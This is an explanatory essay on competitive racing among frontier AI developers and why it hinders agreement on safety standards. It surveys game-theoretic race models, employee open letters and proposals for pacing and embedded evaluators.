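# Arms-race dynamics among AI developers and agreement on safety standards

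## What AI developers are racing for and what they would have to agree on

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They compete for customers, money and staff, and several governments treat their success as a matter of national power. Many people inside these companies fear that the technology is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. They commonly say they carry on because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. If they are right, competition stops developers from agreeing on safety standards, which are shared rules about what they must test, show or limit before they go further.

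The best-known version of the claim is in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. The signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They wanted the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

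These people's testimony carries weight because they know the companies from the inside. But their account is also convenient for developers, since a developer that blames its rivals need not explain its own choices. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' cash is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive is calling for a slower pace, is currently winning it. Most employees also did not sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count made just after publication, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, with senior researchers heavily over-represented.

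### Who competes, and for what

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release many of their models with open weights that anyone can download and run. Governments fund, protect or restrict both groups. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on role-playing exercises, distinguishes races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and races between states. In the exercises, purely commercial races arose especially when governments ignored the risks and left the companies alone. The distinction matters for any agreement because a pact among American companies would not change the race between the American and Chinese governments.

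Money is the most visible stake. Anthropic is preparing to go public and, as Karpf notes, advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown would hurt many people outside the AI companies. Companies also bid for a small pool of researchers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a report that Meta hired an engineer away from Apple with a pay package of more than $200 million.

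Governments have a different goal. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument rests on the assumption that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, they reason, capability would have to jump suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and the new system would have to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Anthropic argues more broadly for an American lead, on the grounds that authoritarian governments that get ahead will shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. A few months' lead on a frontier model does not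 obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances.

Most recently, developers have been racing for a lead in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. A company that comes second with an ordinary product still gets some of the market, but if each model speeds up work on the next, the leader's advantage could keep growing.

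All of this assumes that being first is very valuable, and it may not be. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that latecomers can often use the leader's research for free and enter the market knowing more about customers and regulation. Where that holds, developers have less reason to skimp on safety to move faster. The three assume a moderate first-mover advantage in their analysis but do not predict that one exists.

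### Measure, limit and pace

Even if all the developers wanted an agreement, they would have to settle what to measure, where to set the limit, and how fast anyone may approach it. The measure might be a model's score on a test of hacking ability, or the amount of computing power used to train it. At the limit, a developer must stop until it has shown that certain safeguards work. Below the limit, the agreement might restrict how much a company can increase capability before outside evaluators have had time to study the previous increase. Two companies could agree on the hacking test but disagree about which score is dangerous, or agree on both but disagree about whether to reach that score in six months or three years.

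In his September essay, Amodei called on companies in democratic countries to establish common safety standards and, separately, limits on the rate of progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a company. Their main use in an agreement would be verification, which means checking that each party is keeping its word.

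Of these questions, rivalry most affects the pace of development, because developers that delay directly lose sales and market position. Developers with no commercial interest could still disagree about how to measure safety. Askell and colleagues wrote that the ability to identify and measure the harms of particular systems was extremely limited at the time, and that experts might reach little consensus on whether a given system was safe. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Felstead explains that an agreement among competitors to hold back development can resemble an illegal restriction of output, and that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if their fear of one is mistaken. The lack of a common standard is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that competition is to blame.

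### Two games that look alike

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which all would be better off cooperating, yet each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Their definition loosens an older one by the philosopher Jon Elster, which requires that each party gain by defecting whatever the others do. Under the looser definition, each need only gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do. It therefore covers two different games, which call for different remedies.

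Take two developers, A and B. Each can be careful, accepting delay for the sake of safety work, or go fast. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to A, the second what it is worth to B. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore gains a point by going fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Promising to be careful does not change this, because each developer still gains a point by breaking the promise. A penalty of more than one point for going fast would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival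 does, but someone must be able to detect a breach and impose the penalty.

In the assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma or stag hunt, two of the values change:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each developer does best to be careful if its rival is careful, and still does best to go fast if its rival goes fast. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one where both are careful and a bad one where both go fast. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. On average, caution is then worth 4*p* to A, and speed is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so caution is better when *p* is above one half. Reaching the good outcome doesn't require punishment. It requires enough evidence for each side to believe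 the other will probably be careful, which verification can supply.

The five conditions that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation correspond closely to these numbers. High trust raises *p*. A large shared gain from cooperation raises the payoff when both developers are careful, and a large shared loss from defection lowers the payoff when both are fast. Low exposure raises a careful developer's payoff against a fast rival above 0, and low advantage reduces a fast developer's payoff against a careful rival below 4. A policy that reduces this advantage by making it less profitable to win through carelessness can bring the first table closer to the second.

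Axios calls the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, noting that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, and then disputes that case. Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is worth more to each state than winning. In their view, a state that won a race to superintelligence would have risked war with a rival trying to stop it, loss of control over its own system, and a concentration of power at home that democracy might not survive.

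The dispute is over whether a developer would rather win a hasty race or have every developer, itself included, take care. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends on leaders recognising the dangers, and a leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely may still prefer to win. Their argument also concerns states and superintelligence, so it applies poorly to a company that wants a slightly better product than its competitor's by next quarter.

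Developers may not even face a dilemma. The laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives each player 2 points a round if both choose the unsafe option and only 1 if both choose the safe one. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, because both players prefer being unsafe together to being safe together and so have nothing to negotiate. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Being unsafe together is therefore the worse outcome only when the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. Developers who disagree about the danger may thus also disagree about whether they have a common problem, and penalties or trust won't resolve that disagreement.

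### Racing to the bottom, and racing without an end

In a race to the bottom on safety, competitors end up in the bad corner of either table. As Askell and colleagues describe it, one company moves money and people from safety work to development, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others cut their own safety work to recover. They all end up in roughly the same positions as if they had been careful, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, winning is worth almost nothing even to the winner. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they generally don't compete this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them, which keeps safety from falling below a tolerable level.

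Amodei thinks competition can also spread responsible practices. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes up that concession and argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces its rivals to copy the racing as well as the example.

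The corresponding trap between states is the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, another feels less safe and arms in response, and both end up less secure, although neither meant to attack. This happens because preparations for defence look much like preparations for domination. If American leaders pursue a commanding lead in AI because they fear what China would do with one, Chinese leaders have the same grounds for fear, whatever the Americans intend. This is how *p* falls below one half in the assurance game, even though both parties would have preferred restraint.

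An arms race of this kind has no fixed end. Britain and Germany competed in battleships from 1897 until war broke out in 1914, and no single ship could have ended the contest because what mattered was the relative size of their fleets. A patent race, by contrast, ends when the first inventor to qualify wins the patent. Cooperation is harder in a race for a prize, at least near the end, because if a party breaks an agreement and wins, the others have no later chance to retaliate. In an open-ended race, they can respond to a breach the next year. The leader may also slow down if it is far enough ahead, though Askell and colleagues expect the pressure for speed to persist while the gaps between competitors are small.

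AI development is partly an ongoing competition and partly a race for a single prize. Companies compete indefinitely for revenue and talent, whereas a decisive military advantage would be such a prize. Recursive self-improvement could turn the ongoing competition into a race if the first developer to achieve it gained a permanent lead. Developers who believe such a lead is near have less reason to expect that the threat of future retaliation will keep rivals to an agreement.

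Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Formal models show what follows from given payoffs, but not whether real developers have those payoffs. Experimenters can set the payoffs and watch what people choose, but the stakes are small and the participants don't answer to shareholders or generals. Historical cases involve real stakes, but there are only a handful and each had its own causes. The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a safety commitment under pressure from a rival or simply found it expensive.

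## Models of a single race: why a rival makes caution costly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report later published in *AI & Society* (2016), derives the disadvantage of caution from a few assumptions about the race. In a payoff table, by contrast, a careful developer loses to a fast one because whoever made the table chose numbers with that result. The report models a race in which each team decides only how many precautions to take.

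In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c*, between 0 and some maximum *μ*, which it can't change during the race. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so each increase in safety slows it by an equal amount, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's system runs.

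The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much a team can achieve by skimping on safety. Safety runs only from 0 to 1, so if capabilities run from 0 to 10, a weak team can rarely win by being reckless. If capabilities run from 0 to 0.1, recklessness matters far more than capability.

A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if anyone's causes a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, a measure of how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Enmity depends on what the runner-up stands to lose as well as on any hatred between the teams. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners on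 a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of almost *s* − *d*. If the rival stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *s*, and the rival gets (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

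*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, when *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can, because its safety level is its chance of success. But if its safety level goes above *d*/*e*, the rival overtakes it. It therefore chooses exactly *d*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for the top team.

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, the highest safety level it can choose without giving the rival a reason to undercut it is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If it tried 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.2, and would prefer that roughly one-in-five chance of success to an enemy's victory, which is worth nothing to it. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Because the calculation uses the rival's enmity and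 not the leader's, even a leader that wouldn't mind losing has to cut its precautions if its rival would mind a great deal.

With the same numbers and an enmity of 0.5, an agreement on full safety would raise the leader's payoff from 0.6 to 1 and the rival's from 0.3 to 0.5. The leader would still win, because the more capable team has the higher score when both take equal precautions. The leader would have no reason to break the agreement, but the rival could get more than 0.5 by breaking it and winning with a safety level just under 0.7. With an enmity of 1, the rival gets nothing with or without an agreement, so it has no reason to sign one.

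In this model, the trailing team is the obstacle to a safety standard, and the leading team gains most from one. That fits Karpf's point that the company whose chief executive is calling for a slower pace is also in the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that payments or agreements to share technology might keep laggards from racing.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. In 2013 the three researchers thought the first case was close to the real situation, because organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

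A team that knows nothing must rely on averages. If it cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than a win by an equally safe rival. The cut also makes its own system riskier by *ε* in the one race out of *n* that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so safety falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a wider range of capabilities.

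With an enmity of 1 and capabilities from 0 to 2, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, extra teams increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the leaders. The average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which here falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. As the report notes, splitting existing teams would not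 easily achieve this reduction, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

Surprisingly, a race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If a leader knows that a rival is close behind, it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. A large lead in another race doesn't make up for this, because safety can't go above 1. In the two-team example, the lead is greater than 1 in a quarter of races, and the excess adds no safety. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team is careful even if its rival is just as strong. The winner is then reckless only if every team is weak. As the range of capabilities widens, this becomes unlikely much faster than a close race does.

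Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of at most 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if everyone's capability is public and 78% if each team knows only its own. In the table, too, most of the added risk for two teams comes from each learning its own capability, which raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 33%.

The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are. An inspector checking an agreement would tell them what precautions their rivals are taking. The model has no such inspector, so its result is not an argument against verification.

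### When luck also decides the race

Luck sometimes lets a weaker team make a discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it in a model of two competing states, with the same trade-off between safety and speed. The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how much a lead matters. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1, 82% when *m* is 5, and 95% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety is once again its lead divided by the enmity.

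The more a race depends on luck, the less a state improves its chance of winning by cutting its precautions, so having a rival gives it less reason to cut them. If states don't know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster always rises as luck matters less, unless that risk is zero. If they do know, the risk is higher when luck plays no part than when luck alone decides the race.

Whether openness about capabilities helps also depends on decisiveness. Public information can lead two states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to cut safety drastically if it shows they are close. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and safer when it is below. Armstrong's warning about information therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead is nearly certain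 to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high where a technology builds on an existing one, but they concede that it is hard to quantify. Frontier AI fits both descriptions in part, since developers are improving known methods and looking for new ones.

They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the American missile programme of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a country may race because it wrongly thinks it is losing. It is weaker evidence about safety, since building missiles quickly isn't the same as building them carelessly, and they chose the case to illustrate their model, not to test it.

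In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. This is closer to AI development, where frontier developers test and release many systems and a company can cause a disaster without winning. Each state becomes less careful in this version because part of the benefit of its care goes to its rival. When nobody knows any capabilities and enmity is 1, each state chooses half as much safety if both sides' precautions count equally as it does if only the winner's count. The reduction is smaller if conditions were more than sufficient for each state to choose full safety when only the winner's precautions counted.

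### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Adding a team to Armstrong's race also adds its talent and resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of more competitors from the effect of more resources by holding the industry's total resources, such as money and computing power, fixed. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

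When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe means a loss of 3 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Winning is then worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built the system. But losing to an equally risky rival is worth −0.9, because the catastrophe hits the losers too. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that the firms may therefore as well take part and hope to win.

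This would explain why executives warn of catastrophe and still spend billions on development. It would also explain why they ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to match rivals' speed. The testimony of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore consistent with self-interest and needn't be hypocritical. But a company that wanted rules to protect its lead might say the same things in public, so outsiders can't use the model to determine which motive a company has.

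Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources can make firms safer when there are few of them, because each can do more safety work alongside development, but they increase the danger above the critical number. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too.

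*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. When one company adopts the share that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule (a limit that binds every developer at once) would bring.

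Gan also estimates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for first place. The rest arises because each company counts only its own share of the harm it risks. Which cause looks larger depends on which one is removed from the model first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and a common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and for 44% if that chance is 25%. These figures rest on an assumption about the strength of the contest, which Gan sets at whatever level makes the companies devote half their computing power to research. The contest's share therefore includes any speed that the other forces in the model don't explain, even if companies hurry for another reason, such as overconfidence about safety.

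### Conditions for cooperation

Enmity works against two of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation, low exposure and low advantage. The more a team minds losing, the more it is hurt by being cautious when a rival is not, and the more it gains by overtaking a careful rival. A close race has the same effect, as Askell and colleagues also note, because a small cut in safety can then change who wins. In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. If rivals believed such a promise, it would amount to an enmity of zero towards that project, and a leader could then choose full safety however small its lead.

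Trust, another of the five conditions, has no separate role in Armstrong's model, because each team correctly works out what the others will do. Real developers have to guess. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it, and that visible distrust spreads in the same way. Differing views of the danger make trust harder. A company that thinks its systems are safe sees little danger in going fast, and a more cautious competitor that knows this expects the company not to reciprocate any restraint. This difficulty doesn't arise in the models, because everyone in them agrees on how likely a given level of precaution is to prevent a disaster.

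### What a single decision leaves out

In Armstrong's model all the teams choose at once, so none can respond to what another does. The report describes a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions a little in answer to the others, but the model calculates only the end point. It may therefore understate what restraint can achieve. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the rival 0.3. If the leader dropped out, the rival would win with its level still at 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. But a rival that saw the leader leave would have nobody left to beat and could raise its level to 1. In a race between five companies, though, the four that remained after one left would still be competing with each other.

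The teams in these models also never meet again, so they can't build trust early on or retaliate later. Askell and colleagues therefore think that single-decision games give too pessimistic a picture, though less so if AI progress is very rapid. They also note that real conduct is harder to classify as "cooperate" or "defect" than moves in a game. If an agreement is vague, a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has broken it, and so won't know when to retaliate.

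The models also leave out learning. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms decide when to deploy a risky system. An advantage to going first can make them deploy too early, but they may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can wait until they know how to reduce a technology's risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

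Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita as static games in which players decide once and for all. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can adjust their speed continually, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

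## Models of a race over time: when rivals slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race at full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a constant speed *g*, so if *g* is 0.6, it keeps up with firms that develop at 60% of full speed. No disaster can occur while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

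Until then, a firm that races gains capability, which raises its own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Neither firm counts harm to anyone else, so any restraint in the model comes from self-interest.

### The cost of slowing down together and alone

Suppose two equally capable firms have just reached the level of safety research. If both continue at speed *g*, they run no risk and their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) a year. With a discount rate of *r*, this pacing is worth

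1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

times a firm's current yearly profit. If both race, their profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but they may lose everything at a hazard rate *λ*. Racing is then worth

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

Pacing is therefore better for both firms when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth they give up by slowing down. For cases where the hazard rate rises as firms pull further ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

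If *α* is 0.20, *β* is 0.10, *g* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.15, the cutoff is a hazard rate of 0.04 a year. The results on either side of it are:

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 14.3 | 11.1 | Racing |
| 0.06 | 45% | 9.1 | 11.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 63% | 6.7 | 11.1 | Pacing |

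Firms may not pace even when both would be better off doing so. Predicting what they will do requires finding an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. In this example, pacing can be an equilibrium from 0.04 upwards, where it is worth at least as much as racing. Below 0.04 it can't be, because either firm could break away and get at least the value of racing whatever its rival did. But racing also remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.08 here.

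The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Either way it loses some of its own growth, but if its rival slows down too, the rival takes less from it. Between 0.04 and 0.08, the firms are therefore in something like the assurance game, where each does best to be careful only if it expects the other to be. Above 0.08, the danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

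At a hazard rate of 0.02, firms that race forever will eventually cause a disaster, which would alarm most people. The firms race anyway because they count only their own profits and, at a discount rate of 15%, care little about profits decades away. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of society's losses. The region where only racing lasts is therefore a warning about what profit-seeking firms would do without regulation, but is little help in judging which risks are acceptable.

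### Starting late, and starting ahead

Pacing is harder to begin once the firms are far ahead of safety research. They must then pause until the research catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous during the pause. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.06, two equally capable firms would accept a pause of up to about 1.8 years. If safety research needed longer, they would rather keep racing, even though both would have chosen to pace from the start.

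A leading firm has a further reason to hesitate, because it may lose its lead by slowing down. In Armstrong's race, the leader keeps its lead if everyone agrees to be careful, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or pauses while the firm behind races until it catches up. Sometimes the leader does better to race a little further first and pause later, and if safety research is far behind, the leader may never pause. Because pacing lets the rival catch up in this model, it gives some reason to doubt that a leading company calling for pacing must be trying to protect its lead. However, a real agreement, unlike the model's equilibrium, could freeze the ranking.

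Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If *g* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, both cutoffs in the example fall by half, to 0.02 and 0.04. Patience also helps if the hazard rate grows during a race, since a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. But if the hazard rate rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do, because the gap then opens so slowly.

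So far, each firm's plan has depended only on where both firms currently stand. If plans can depend on the whole history of the race, a firm can threaten to race forever after any breach by its rival. This threat is credible as long as the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. In that case, the firms can sustain pacing permanently whenever both prefer it to racing.

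Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper bound on the probability of a disaster by any given date, across all equilibria of this wider kind. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing, because its rival would lose its own profits in a disaster and so has a reason to be careful, which also protects the firm that paused. Every equilibrium must give each firm at least this minimum, which rules out paths with too much accumulated risk. The bound requires safety research to advance at more than half of full speed and a discount rate higher than *α*. Even so, when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough, two firms that start level with safety research race for ever in every equilibrium.

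### The delay before a rival can see

A company can use a new model internally for months before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe the capability. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race for the length of the lag before its rival responds. If the lag is a year and *g* is 0.6, the firm gains a lead worth almost five months of full-speed development, which it keeps even if its rival then races too.

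An agreement can survive a longer delay when the firms want it more. In the running example, pacing lasts only if the lag is shorter than about 17 months when the hazard rate is 0.045, but it can survive a lag of up to seven years when the rate is 0.06. Above the upper cutoff of 0.08, it can survive any lag, and below 0.04 it fails however open the firms are. The profit rates in the example are invented, so these lengths of time are not forecasts, but the example does show that prompt information matters most to firms that only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

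In the race model, the lag delays a firm's profits and the risk of disaster, as well as its rival's view of what it has done. Real developers can profit from a hidden AI system immediately by using it to build the next one. That would make breaches more tempting than the race model implies. A system that does dangerous work inside a company could also cause a disaster before anyone outside knows it exists.

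Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. They give the example of METR, an independent organisation that assesses frontier models. If an evaluator reported a company's internal progress, rivals could respond to a breach before the new model reached the market. Companies might accept this out of self-interest, since a firm that commits to revealing its progress makes it safer for its rival to slow down.

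### How far a common rule would slow three companies

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint can last, but they don't estimate how much slower or safer it would make AI development. Gan estimates both for three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, companies that race devote half their computing power to capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. If the companies also raise the share of computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance falls to 4.1%.

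This common rule is closer to a pause than to a modest slowdown, because it cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. The takeoff lasts only about four times as long because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research. A milder rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than a year is much less safe, reducing the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best.

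Gan compares the incentives by asking how much another month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to make up for getting the rewards later. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of this, 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger its own work creates, and another 7.5 because a company that delays alone is more likely to lose the commercial prize.

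Gan's figure of 65% for the contest's share of the extra risk is the average of two very different results. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If he first makes each company count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then brings only the remaining 39% of the improvement. The two causes magnify each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second.

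Nobody has measured most of the inputs. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chooses the strength of the contest to match the assumed racing speed, and at that strength a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a given rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as strong, companies would devote only 8% to research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%; if it were twice as strong, the figures would be 95% and 81%. No strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or its chance of catastrophe is below about 12%.

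The model is therefore better at comparing policies than at showing why real companies hurry. When only one company follows the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three.

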